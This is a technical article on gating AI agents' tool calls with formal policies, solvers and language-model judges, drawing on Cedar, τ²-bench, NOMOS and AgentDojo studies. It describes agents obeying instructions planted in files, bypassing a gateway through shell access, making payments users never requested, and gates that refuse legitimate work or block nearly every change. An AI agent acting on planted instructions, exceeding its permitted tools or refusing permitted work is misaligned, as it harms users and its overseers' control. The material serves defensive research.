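An agent's request combines facts about the user, such as the customer's tier, with arguments for the tool call. The facts come from an identity token signed by an identity provider, so the model can't change them without invalidating the signature. The model writes the arguments, and it may have misread the conversation or followed an attacker's instructions.

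AWS notes that a policy can still restrict the arguments to permitted values. How much this guarantees depends on how the tool uses the arguments. The refund amount is an instruction, since the tool pays out the amount it receives. If the policy allows at most 500 dollars, no single call can pay out more, whatever the model outputs, provided the tool doesn't add anything to the amount, such as shipping costs.

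Other arguments in a tool call are claims about the world. AWS gives the example of a rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and states that the rule will always deny such refunds. But the rule reads the date from `context.input`, which the model writes, so it guarantees only that the date *in the call* is recent. If the model gives last week's date for a two-year-old order, the rule won't block the refund. The reason "damaged" in the shop's policy has the same weakness.

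There are several ways to strengthen such a rule:

- **Compare the argument with a signed fact.** One risk that AWS mentions is an agent that looks up one customer's data while serving another. A rule can permit the look-up only if the customer number in the call equals the one in the token. The model still writes the number, but only the correct one passes. This works if the token belongs to the customer. If the agent uses a token of its own, as `refund-agent` appears to, the token doesn't show whom the agent is serving.
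- **Let the tool look up the fact.** The refund tool can read the order date from the shop's database and refuse old orders itself. The check then lies outside the policy, where the solver can't analyze it.
- **Compare the argument with an earlier result.** In an example from AWS, an agent may transfer money to an account only if another tool returned that account's number within the past hour. The model can no longer invent an account number, though it can still pick the wrong one of several accounts it has looked up.

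Cedar alone isn't enough for the rule about earlier results, because it evaluates each request without any history. AWS wrote the rule in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose conditions can refer to earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't support these conditions. A company that adds them to a set of policies can no longer analyze that set formally. It may therefore want to keep the most important rules, such as the refund limit, in plain Cedar and analyze them separately before adding any others. Adding a `forbid` rule with a history condition afterwards can only reduce access, so a proven upper limit still holds.

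### A natural extension?

AWS calls the use of these techniques for agents "a natural extension" of its work on cloud permissions, such as IAM Access Analyzer. The comparison is reasonable for single tool calls, because a call has the same parts as an access request and the questions about policies are the same. Cutler and colleagues also could translate each policy in a sample of real AWS cloud policies into Cedar by hand fairly directly.

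There is much less evidence that the approach makes agents safer. In its article, AWS doesn't report how often the solver finds mistakes in customers' policies, or how many harmful calls the gateway has blocked. It claims that feedback from the solver "significantly improves" the rules that a language model drafts, but gives no figure. The research on Cedar was peer-reviewed and the code is public, but none of the paper's test applications (a to-do list and models of file sharing and code hosting) involve agents.

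InfoQ, an outside source that reports no tests of its own, observes that Cedar can restrict a single action but can't describe a sequence, and that many of the rules companies want for agents concern sequences, such as getting approval before acting. AWS's decision to build Dogwood as a separate language supports this point, because its engineers did so to avoid losing Cedar's formal analysis by adding history to it. Cedar therefore extends naturally from cloud permissions to individual tool calls, but not to rules that depend on what the agent did before.

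### Calls that bypass the gateway

All of this applies only to calls that pass through the gateway. If `support-bot` can also run shell commands and has a password for the shop's payment system, it can pay a refund without calling the `refund` tool. The gateway doesn't evaluate that payment, so a proof about the policy doesn't cover it.

The company has to close such routes by making its systems refuse requests that don't come from the gateway. Since June 2026, customers who host agents on AWS can configure them to accept calls only from a particular gateway, according to the AWS release notes. This protects an agent from calls that bypass the gateway, but it doesn't stop the agent from contacting other systems directly, so each of those systems needs its own restriction.

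For systems in the cloud, an ordinary access policy can prevent an agent from bypassing the gateway, just as one can reserve changes to servers for the Terraform pipeline. The policy on the shop's payment records could allow access only from the refund tool, while the policy on the agent's own identity allows it only to call the gateway. Zelkova can check both policies without any adaptation for agents.

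## Turning written rules into formal ones

Cloud permissions are formal from the start because engineers write them in a policy language. Most of an organization's other rules are written in prose, in handbooks, contracts and instructions to staff. Before a policy engine or a solver can apply such a rule to an agent's tool calls, somebody has to translate it into a formal language, and the translation can be wrong even if the rule is one line long.

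AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, part of the documentation for its agent gateway, gives the example of a refund tool with two requirements: only the user John may process refunds, and the limit is "$500 or less". The sample policy tests for `context.input.amount < 500`, so it stops John from processing a refund of exactly $500, which the written rule allows.

A solver could find this immediately by looking for an amount that satisfies (amount ≤ 500) ∧ ¬(amount < 500). The only such amount is 500. But the first condition, amount ≤ 500, is a formal version of the written rule, and somebody has to write it before the solver can compare the policy with it. The same is true of the gift-card hole in the shop's refund policy.

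The kind of requirement also matters. An upper bound like the one the shop's managers wrote wouldn't expose the mistake, because John's policy is stricter than the rule. Only a lower bound, requiring that John be able to refund any amount up to and including 500 dollars, would expose it. *AutoCedar* (2026), a system in which a language model drafts Cedar policies, uses both kinds of bound and calls them ceilings and floors. Each of the 221 tasks in its benchmark comes with formal bounds, and a verifier checks the draft against them. If a company starts from a handbook, somebody has to write these bounds first.

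### Four attempts at an airline's policy

Several research groups have tried to translate the policies in τ²-bench into formal rules. In this benchmark, an agent serves simulated customers and a program scores the final state of the database. The airline part has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy. The policy's rules range from a simple maximum of five passengers per reservation to detailed conditions for when a customer may cancel, rebook or receive compensation.

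Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, tried four ways of turning this document into formulas for the solver Z3:

1. A language model wrote the formulas directly. They contained syntax errors, undefined names and incomplete rules, and the solver couldn't use them.
2. The model received the solver's error messages and corrected its formulas. This produced 50 to 60 lines with correct syntax, but many essential rules were missing.
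3. An automated reasoning tool in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for language models, produced about 600 lines. A language model acting as judge estimated that they covered about 95 percent of the policy. Many rules were still too weak to block the calls they should have blocked.
4. The researchers gave the same tool extra instructions and then corrected the result by hand.

The second attempt failed because a solver's error messages cover only what is in the formulas, so they can flag an undefined name but not the missing rule about baggage.

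In the fourth attempt, the researchers added missing definitions, converted timestamps and simplified variables. They also ran the benchmark to find and repair weak rules. This is a sensible way to debug a translation, but they then evaluated their gate on the same benchmark, so it may perform worse on new tasks. Winston and colleagues conclude that checking a translation for completeness still requires manual review.

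### "If" and "only if"

One error from the third attempt shows how a rule can be present and still block nothing. The airline lets a customer cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, if it is a business flight, or if travel insurance covers the reason. The tool translated the first of these grounds as an implication. With *W* for "booked within the last 24 hours" and *C* for "cancellation is allowed", the formula is

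*W* ⇒ *C*

Suppose a customer booked three days ago and none of the other grounds applies. The gate adds "*W* is false" to the formula. It also adds *C*, because the agent is trying to cancel, and uses the solver to check whether all of this can be true together. The implication holds whenever *W* is false, so nothing contradicts *C*. The solver returns "satisfiable", and the gate allows the cancellation. The original formula can never block a cancellation, because it is true whenever *C* is true.

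The formula lacks the "only if", which human readers supply without noticing. With *A*, *B* and *I* for the other three grounds, the missing half is

*C* ⇒ (*W* ∨ *A* ∨ *B* ∨ *I*)

For the three-day-old booking, all four grounds are false, so *C* must be false too. This contradicts the *C* that the gate added. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", and the gate blocks the call.

The damage also depends on the test the gate applies. Winston and colleagues' gate allows a call if the policy doesn't rule it out. A stricter gate would allow the call only if permission follows from the policy, meaning that *C* is true in every case that fits the facts. That gate would refuse the three-day-old booking even with the faulty formula, since *C* could be false.

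*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon Bedrock feature that translates a written policy into formulas and checks a chatbot's answers against them. It labels an answer "valid" only if the answer follows from the policy, and "satisfiable" if the answer could be either true or false. If a gate on an agent's actions treats "satisfiable" as permission, it can allow actions that the policy has not been shown to permit.

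The stricter question doesn't help if a prohibition is missing. The airline's agent must not cancel a trip once the customer has flown any part of it. If the translation omits this rule, *W* ⇒ *C* approves the cancellation of a half-flown trip that the customer booked yesterday.

### Rules that could never work

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns a written policy into rules for a gate. It works in four passes:

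1. **Parse.** A program splits the document into clauses.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes candidate rules for each clause. It does this five times, so that a vote can later discard candidates that appear in only a minority of the runs.
3. **Resolve.** A program checks each candidate against the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. **Materialize.** A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

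The model picks conditions, such as "cabin is basic economy" or "cancellation ineligible", from a fixed list and names the tools that each condition should guard. People prepare the list in advance, and each condition has its own program code. The list for three parts of τ²-bench has 34 conditions.

Much of the translation therefore happens before the compiler runs. For instance, the code for "cancellation ineligible" must already contain the airline's grounds for cancellation. Yu and colleagues call the resulting rule, which blocks a cancellation if no listed ground holds, the contrapositive of the airline's sentence, but it is the inverse. Unlike the contrapositive, the inverse does not follow from the original sentence, so whoever wrote the condition had to assume that the listed grounds are the only ones.

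Even with a fixed list to choose from, the model proposed many rules that would have failed in use:

| Defect in a candidate rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| blocks the tools needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| demands the customer's confirmation before merely reading data | 5 | 0 |
| tests an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| needs a tool that doesn't exist in this domain | 5 | 0 |
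| applies to all tools and can't be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
| all structural defects | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

The first defect comes from a login rule. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by looking them up by email address, or by name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool, including the two look-up tools, until authentication has succeeded, so no customer could ever have logged in. The compiler has a table of the tools that can satisfy each condition, and it exempts those tools from the rule.

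A rule that tests a nonexistent argument would block its tool permanently. In a version of the compiler for another benchmark, a rule with the same mistake instead never matched, so it let every call through, as the Terraform rule about `aws_iam` did.

The compiler shipped 10 of the 79 airline candidates and 5 of the 53 retail candidates. Because the model ran five times, most of the others were duplicates rather than errors, and the compiler merged them (42 airline and 45 retail). The repetition also affects the percentages in the table, since a single misreading can count up to five times.

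Yu and colleagues also generated a new set of candidates for each domain and compiled it with every check switched off. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 for airlines and 3 of the 5 for retail could never have worked. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake on the airline policy, so a more capable translator may still need the checks.

The checks take little compute because they only compare names in lists, but they examine one rule at a time. If two rules each block the tool needed to satisfy the other, both will pass. The checks also can't detect a missing rule, and the compiler found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy.

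### Replaying recorded conversations

A rule can pass all these checks and still mean the opposite of the sentence it was translated from. While developing the compiler, Yu and colleagues also translated a telecom policy under which the agent must always check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill *is* overdue, the only time when they are appropriate. The rule passed the checks because the tool existed, its arguments fitted, and the condition could change.

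Yu and colleagues caught the problem with this rule by replaying recorded conversations that the benchmark had scored as successful. The agent in these recordings had worked without a gate. For each rule and each tool it guards, they counted how many of the agent's calls the rule would have refused. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests but none of the 44 calls to the other tool it guarded, which reactivates a phone line. The remedy was therefore to detach the rule from the payment-request tool and keep it on the reactivation tool.

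The method flags a rule for a tool if the rule refuses at least 90 percent of the calls. A conversation scored as a success may still include calls that weren't permitted, so a few refusals don't necessarily mean the rule is wrong. But the method also misses rules that only occasionally refuse legitimate calls.

One of the compiled airline rules blocked an action that the policy allows. The policy says that customers can't modify basic economy flights, and the compiler blocked the tool for changing flights whenever the booking was basic economy. But customers with basic economy tickets may upgrade their cabin, and the agent uses the same tool for that. The replay didn't flag the rule. Comparing the compiled rules with a handwritten set didn't reveal the problem either, because the handwritten set contained the same mistake. Yu and colleagues found it by having another language model judge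 the refusals against the full policy and then checking the disputed cases.

Replay detects only unwanted refusals, so it can't reveal that a rule is missing or too weak. The formula *W* ⇒ *C* would get a perfect score.

### A policy that blocked nearly every change

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used replay to measure how much of a written policy their translation covers. Their program translates an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar. A language model drafts the rules, and Cedar's tools check the syntax and the schema and look for contradictions and rules that have no effect. Another model then judges whether the draft matches the original text, and the first model revises the draft based on both sets of results.

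Mondl and colleagues tested the program on a policy with 88 rules for an agent that works with medical records. Other researchers had written the policy with the help of a language model and coded 23 of its rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of the agent under six sets of conditions. The Cedar policy blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to change a record under one set of conditions, and between 94 and 100 percent of such runs under the other five.

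Mondl and colleagues take the high rate as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 handwritten ones. They may be right, but a policy that forbids every change would score at least as well. The two rules that matched most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before any change, which the recorded agents had evidently not done. Yu and colleagues' method might well flag such a rule, and someone would then have to decide whether the rule or the agent was at fault. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks an agent could still complete, though they warn that developers may switch off a policy that is too narrow.

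Cedar's tools found no contradiction here because the policy permits changes if the value `pending_write_confirmed` is true. A separate program sets this value based on the conversation. If that program wrongly treats "yes, I see" as a confirmation, the Cedar rule will allow the change, and analyzing the Cedar text can't reveal the error.

### Comparing several translations

If nobody has stated the intended rule formally, a second translation might serve as a check on the first. Amazon's service compares translations in this way when it checks chatbot answers. Three language-model calls translate the same answer, and a solver tests whether the translations are equivalent. By default, the service approves an answer only if all three translations agree.

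An and colleagues tested this on 1,689 decisions, using policies that no person had corrected. Requiring agreement cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169, out of 1,131 answers that should have been approved. The paper reports 99.4 percent soundness and 14.9 percent recall. Soundness here means the measured share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, rather than a logical guarantee.

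In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a rule into logic, translate the result back into English, and translate that English into logic again. If a solver finds the two formulas equivalent, this is evidence that the first translation was faithful. If the formulas differ, the researchers try to find and repair the faulty step.

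This method could easily miss the mistake in the rule for John's refunds. The faulty condition `amount < 500` translates into English as "less than $500", which translates back into `amount < 500`, so the two formulas match. AWS's documentation has an example of each step. The page with the sample policy describes the condition as "less than $500", and another page shows AWS's tool converting this wording into `< 500`.

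Agreement between attempts is also weak evidence if they all contain the same misreading. In Yu and colleagues' airline compilation, five candidates attached a clause about insurance to the tool for changing flights, which lacks the argument that the clause's condition tests. With five runs, a majority vote would probably have kept this rule, but the check on arguments removed it.

When translations of a rule disagree, the rule itself may be unclear. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several models translate requirements about sequences of events into formulas, then uses the differences between the formulas to guide the models towards a common one. The paper also examined existing benchmarks for this task, found ambiguities and inconsistencies, and removed 48.43 percent of the data. The removed data included many short requirements that researchers had already paired with a "correct" formula.

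### What human reviewers contribute

An and colleagues measured how human review changed a formal version of the airline Ryanair's refund policy. Reviewers could read the formulas in logic or in simple English that a program generated from templates. They also had a list of warnings, such as contradictory rules, and could run test questions. The work took several person-hours. On 62 test questions, wrong approvals fell from two to zero, and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20, out of a possible 44. Only about a third of the questions were held out from the review, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the formulas to the tests.

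Some of the errors were in the translation. The policy begins by stating broadly that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Later it lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline denied boarding. The service had translated both parts as rules without exceptions. When a test question involved a passenger who was denied boarding, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the two rules. The reviewers could then correct the first rule using the policy's text.

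Other problems were in the policy itself. Under the policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who waited and then took the flight. Some other refunds clearly require that the passenger did not travel. Both readings produce consistent formulas, so only somebody who knows what the airline intends can choose between them.

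Review gets harder as policies grow. Amazon's service produced 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables from a 274-page document. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) reduces how much people have to read. A language model writes a specification in Lean, then the code that checks it, and then a proof that the code matches the specification. Since a computer checks the proof, people need to review only the specification. LeanGuard, a similar system, also depends on this review because its guarantees hold relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs (*LEANGUARD*, 2026).

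### What each check can catch

The checks need different inputs and find different errors:

| Check | What it needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| schema and tool lists | the tools, their arguments, and which tools satisfy which conditions | missing arguments, the login deadlock | the reversed rule about overdue bills |
| solver, policy alone | the formal policy | contradictions, rules that never match or always match | `< 500` in place of `≤ 500` |
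| solver, with a stated requirement | the policy and formal bounds | any difference from the bounds | a mistake in the bounds |
| tests | sample calls with the expected decisions | errors in the cases tested | the 500-dollar refund, if no test uses that amount |
| replay | recorded conversations | rules that refuse routine work | rules that are missing or too weak |
| human review | somebody who knows the policy | wrong meanings and missing rules | whatever the reviewer overlooks |

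The first two checks are worth running on every translation because they need little preparation and remove rules that would fail immediately. A solver can also check whether each prohibition could ever block a call. That check would have exposed *W* ⇒ *C* without any formal statement of the airline's intent.

**None of these checks can detect that a consistent, workable rule differs from what the organization meant unless someone who knows the intended meaning supplies it.** That person can state it as a formal bound, give the expected result of a test, or review the rule. Even a skilled logician can confirm that a formula matches one reading of the sentence about delayed flights without knowing whether the airline meant that reading.

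Software can make this person's task easier by turning a difference between formulas into a concrete case. When translations of an answer differ in meaning, Amazon's service returns two of them with a set of values that satisfies one but not the other. If there is only one translation, a program can still pick values at and around every limit in the policy, and the person can say what should happen for each. For the refund tool, one question would be whether John may refund exactly 500 dollars, which a manager can answer without reading any Cedar.

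## Checking each tool call before it runs

Once an organization has formal rules, a gate can apply them to every tool call an agent proposes. But the call rarely contains all the facts the rules depend on. When `support-bot` proposes a refund, the decision may also depend on what the customer bought, whether it arrived broken, and whether the customer agreed to the amount. Gates differ in where they get these facts and what they do when one is missing.

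### From a proposed call to an answer

A gate handles each call in five steps:

1. Intercept the call before the tool runs, while the agent waits.
2. Collect the facts that the rules need, for example from the order record.
3. Evaluate the rules on the call and the facts.
4. Allow the call, block it, or hold it until a person decides.
5. After a refusal, return a reason in place of the tool's result, so that the agent can change its plan.

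*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that works this way with 14 common toolkits for building agents. It searches each call's arguments for 22 suspicious patterns, such as fragments of database commands, and then applies the company's policy. A risky call waits up to five minutes for a reviewer, who sees the full arguments and what made the call look risky. The developers report in a preprint that the gate blocked all 48 attacks in a suite they had put together and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were ordinary database queries containing "or", which attackers use to add a condition that is always true.

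The designer has to decide what happens if the gate crashes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, let the call proceed, so that a bug in the gate can't stop legitimate work. But then any input that crashes the gate also gets past it. For a tool that pays out money, blocking the call is safer.

The reason in step 5 should name the rule and the fact behind the decision, such as "refunds above 200 dollars need a damage report, and this order has none". `support-bot` can then ask the customer for photos instead of trying 299 dollars next. Reddy and colleagues suspect that part of the improvement they measured comes from such messages and not from the blocking alone. But reasons don't always help. On one of their tasks the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five trials, so a gate should also limit retries.

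### Tools that accept forbidden calls

Reddy and colleagues' workshop paper shows why a gate can help even when the agent has the policy in its instructions. They used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark from the previous section. The benchmark's cancellation tool cancels any existing reservation, whether or not the policy allows it. In 78 percent of the failures they observed with a small model, no error message appeared, and the conversation looked fine even though the database was wrong.

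The four gates are short, hand-written programs that each read the database before a change. With the gates, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a second set of runs with different random seeds gave almost the same gain. In one task, the customer lies about the booking to get a cancellation. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, but at most once in 16 without them, because it believed the customer.

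The gates didn't help on the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden calls. With the gates, 37 of 64 runs succeeded, compared with 40 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. If a company can change its tools, it may do better to put such checks inside them.

### A gate that uses a solver

Winston and colleagues' gate uses the translated formulas described in the previous section. Each tool has a list of relevant variables and one formula that represents permission. When the agent proposes a call, a language model extracts values for those variables from the conversation and the call's arguments. The gate adds these values to the policy and uses Z3 to check whether they are compatible with permission.

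If the assertions can't all be true together, the gate blocks the call and returns the unsatisfiable core, a small subset of them that is contradictory on its own. For a late cancellation, the core might consist of the rule about grounds for cancelling and the facts that exclude each ground. The agent then gets up to three attempts at a new plan before control returns to the customer.

This test has a weakness even if the translation is perfect. Take the airline's cancellation rule with its "only if" restored, where *C* again stands for permission and the letters in brackets for a recent booking, a cancellation by the airline, a business flight and an insured reason:

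*C* ⇔ (*W* ∨ *A* ∨ *B* ∨ *I*)

Suppose a customer booked an economy flight three days ago and the flight is still scheduled. The customer has insurance, but the agent never asked why they want to cancel. *W*, *A* and *B* are therefore false, and *I* is unknown. The gate adds *C* and checks whether all the constraints can be satisfied together. They can, because the solver can set *I* to true, so the gate allows the cancellation even though the customer hasn't given a reason.

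The stricter gate allows a call only if the rules and facts *entail* permission, so it adds ¬*C* instead of *C*. The solver reports "satisfiable" with *I* set to false, so permission doesn't follow and the gate holds the call. This assignment also shows which fact is missing, so the agent can ask for the reason and try again.

Running both queries separates four situations:

| Rules and facts with *C* | Rules and facts with ¬*C* | Meaning | What the gate should do |
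|---|---|---|---|
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | permission follows | allow |
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | the policy rules the call out | block |
| satisfiable | satisfiable | a fact is missing | get the fact or ask a person |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | the rules and facts contradict each other | hold the call and report an error |

The last row, which is easy to overlook, applies when the language model extracts contradictory statements, such as "business" from one message and "economy" from another. Nothing can then satisfy the formula, with or without *C*. A gate that ran only the entailment query would allow the call, because contradictory statements entail everything.

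Neither query protects against a wrong fact, for example when a customer falsely claims to have booked last night and the language model records the claim as true.

In their preprint, Winston and colleagues tested the gate on the 50 airline tasks with four trials each. The share of state-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half without the gate to 29 percent with it, but the agent also made fewer correct calls. They appear to have counted calls as invalid when they didn't match the ones the benchmark expects, so some of the invalid calls may have been mistakes that the policy allowed. The remaining errors could come from weak rules, wrong or missing facts, or the agent's own mistakes, and the results don't separate these causes. Task success improved slightly and became more consistent. With the gate, the rate of success in all four trials was 26 percent lower than the single-trial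 rate, compared with 40 percent lower without it.

### A gate that keeps its own record of facts

The gate in NOMOS, Yu and colleagues' system, uses no solver or language model while the agent works. It keeps a record of facts, which it updates only from the fields in tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent's claims don't change the record. If the agent reads in a document that "the customer has approved this transfer" and believes it, the gate still records no approval.

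Each rule blocks a call either while some condition holds or until some condition holds. When the fact needed to check the condition is missing, an "until" rule blocks the call, while a "while" rule lets it through. Yu and colleagues therefore use "until" rules for confirmations and authorizations.

A confirmation also covers only one attempt at a tool call. In one run, a customer agreed to a booking, the booking tool rejected the call because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking the customer again. The gate blocked the second attempt, and the agent transferred the customer to a human. This is a strict reading of consent, but it prevents an agent from changing the details of a booking after the customer has said yes.

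To measure violations, Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules by hand (16 for the airline and 11 for retail) and replayed the recorded conversations against them. The agent was a fairly small open model.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls that reached the tools | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a rule | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
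| Runs that passed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Runs that passed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

With the gate, the airline agent attempted about as many changes as before but made only a third as many, because the gate blocked 226 of them. The retail agent made almost as many changes as before, so its lower violation rate isn't explained by the agent doing less. Slightly fewer retail runs passed, but the difference could be due to chance.

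Much of the gate's effect comes from enforcing the rule that the customer must agree before each change. This rule accounted for 61 percent of refusals on the airline tasks and 84 percent on the retail tasks. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the violation rate without the gate is only 36.8 percent for airline and 13.6 percent for retail. The gate still lowers these rates to 2.6 and 5.3 percent.

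More than half of the 40 remaining retail violations fall under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. A clause missing from both sets of rules would not appear in the table. The work is also a preprint by the developers of a commercial system. They have published the rules and the checker, but not the system's code.

### Attacks on a simulated bank

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for attacks in which someone plants instructions in the data that an agent reads. τ²-bench has no such attacks, although its customers may be wrong or dishonest. AgentDojo simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, and combines ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals. The banking part has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which make 144 combinations. In one of them, a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file contains an instruction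 to send money to an attacker's account first.

The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. Ordinary programs compute these figures from the state of the simulated bank, because a language model judge might also obey the planted instructions.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a policy that a language model writes from the user's request. The policy allows only the tools and arguments the task needs, and the model proposes updates as the agent learns more. For instance, if the agent looks up the user's Slack name and finds "alice", the new policy can restrict messages to that recipient.

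A solver compares each new policy with the old one, as Zelkova does. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed, the update takes effect at once. Any other update needs approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. A planted instruction may lead the language model to propose a wider policy, but that policy can't take effect without this approval. In Shi and colleagues' own tests on AgentDojo, the attackers' success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and 6 percent of updates needed approval.

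Yu and colleagues ran both gates on the banking tasks with the same agent model:

| | Attack succeeds | Task completed under attack | Task completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Most of Progent's failures occurred on two requests to pay a bill. Neither request specifies the account to pay, so a policy derived from it can't restrict the recipient, and a payment to the attacker's account is allowed. NOMOS takes its rule from a written policy that applies to every request and allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who already appear in the account's history. This rule blocks the payment to the attacker, but it also blocks the legitimate payment of the bill, because the bill's account number appears only in the file.

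The setup of the comparison favours NOMOS in some respects. NOMOS's developers ran the comparison, and they could test only the version of Progent in which a language model writes the policies. AgentDojo has no written policy, so they wrote one, knowing the attacks, and revised it once after runs without attacks showed that it blocked too much. With only 16 tasks, the difference between the two gates in runs without attacks could also be due to chance.

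### A payment to a known payee

Although the table shows zero successful attacks, the agent made a payment the user never asked for in 8 of 288 attacked runs. The money went to someone already in the account's history, nearly always a friend with whom the user had recently had pizza. One of the attacker's goals is a transfer that mentions this friend's account number. The benchmark counts these runs as failed attacks because the attacker got nothing, but the user still lost money.

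The rule about recipients permits such a payment because the friend is a known payee. Another clause of the policy forbids changes that the user didn't request, but the program that checks it treats any payment to a known payee as requested. With a second agent model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totaled $41,250. Most of that was four transfers of $10,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question. A better rule would allow a payment only if the user requested that specific payment, but Yu and colleagues haven't tested one.

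An attacker could also exploit the account history by sending the user a small sum. The attacker's account may appear in the history and count as known from then on. AgentDojo's attackers can't do this, so the results don't cover it. A policy can prevent this attack by accepting only recipients the user has paid before.

The amount of legitimate work such a rule blocks depends on where the agent normally finds its targets. Without attacks, the gate lowered the share of completed tasks from 75.0 to 70.0 percent for travel, from 87.5 to 65.0 percent for office work, and from 90.5 to 14.3 percent for Slack. Slack users ask for things like a summary of an article Bob posted, and the agent gets the web address from Bob's message. The gate can't distinguish that address from an attacker's, because the user typed neither.

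### Rules for programs and rules for judges

Microsoft and Google both offer gates for tool calls, but they take opposite approaches to evaluating the rules.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which was in public preview in April 2026, checks each call against rules written in YAML (a plain format for settings), Rego or Cedar. It returns "allow", "deny" or "require approval", and always gives the same answer for the same call and facts. Microsoft reports that each check takes less than a millisecond with typical rules. Microsoft also tested agents protected only by safety instructions in the prompt, and found a violation rate of 26.67 percent on 60 test prompts. This is a good reason to check calls before they run, but it doesn't show how well the toolkit does so. AWS's AgentCore is a similar tool.

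Google Cloud's semantic governance policies are rules in plain English, such as "Accept refund requests only where the amount is $80 or less." A language model applies them without translating them into a formal language. It reads the rule, the user's request, the conversation and the proposed call, then returns ALLOW or DENY with an explanation that the agent can pass on. By default it also checks whether the call fits what the user asked for. If someone asks for a calendar summary and the agent proposes to send an email, the model should return DENY even if no rule mentions email. Google's documentation gives no error rates.

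The two approaches suit different rules:

| Rule | Formal rules | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| refunds of at most 80 dollars | exact | can express it, but may misjudge a call |
| payments only to known recipients | exact, if the gate tracks who is known | has to work it out from the conversation |
| the call serves the user's request | only rough substitutes, such as "the recipient is known" | can express it directly |
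| exceptions only for a good reason | only if a person or model supplies the verdict as a fact | can express it, but verdicts may vary |

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compares three versions of the same policy, written as logic rules, handwritten code and instructions to a language model. All three received the same prepared facts and decided all 20 scenarios correctly. This was an easy test, because there were few scenarios and Ravindran and Deochake had designed them together with the rules. The language model needed about 3,300 tokens (short pieces of text) for each decision, which is a lot when a few lines of code can make the same decision.

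Judging is harder when the model has to find the facts itself. Yu and colleagues gave a leading commercial model the full conversations and had it review a sample of their checker's verdicts. The two disagreed in 77 cases about a clause that the checker covered, and in 30 of these the model was wrong according to the records. For example, it decided that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed the 24-hour limit. The checker was wrong in three cases, and nearly all the rest depended on how one reads the policy.

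The same researchers also replaced their gate with a language model on the airline tasks. Task success didn't differ significantly, but an average run took 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3. When they switched to a model they could run locally, 16 percent of tasks passed all five trials, half the share with their own gate.

A company can combine the two by using formal rules for everything they can express and a judge for the rest. The judge should be able to refuse a call that the rules allow, but never to allow one that they forbid. An attacker who fools the judge with a planted instruction can then do only what the formal rules already allow. Google likewise presents its semantic policies as an addition to ordinary access control, not a replacement.

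### What to measure

Anyone who builds or buys a gate needs at least four figures: how often it permits a call it should refuse, how often it refuses a call it should permit, how long each check takes, and how many tasks the agent still completes.

The best way to count wrong permits is to review the calls that ran, using a checker that doesn't share the gate's rules. Benchmark scores can undercount or overcount them. AgentDojo's score missed the payments to known payees. It also counted 11 attacks on Slack as successful even though the gate had blocked every harmful call, because for that task the benchmark scores the calls an agent attempts.

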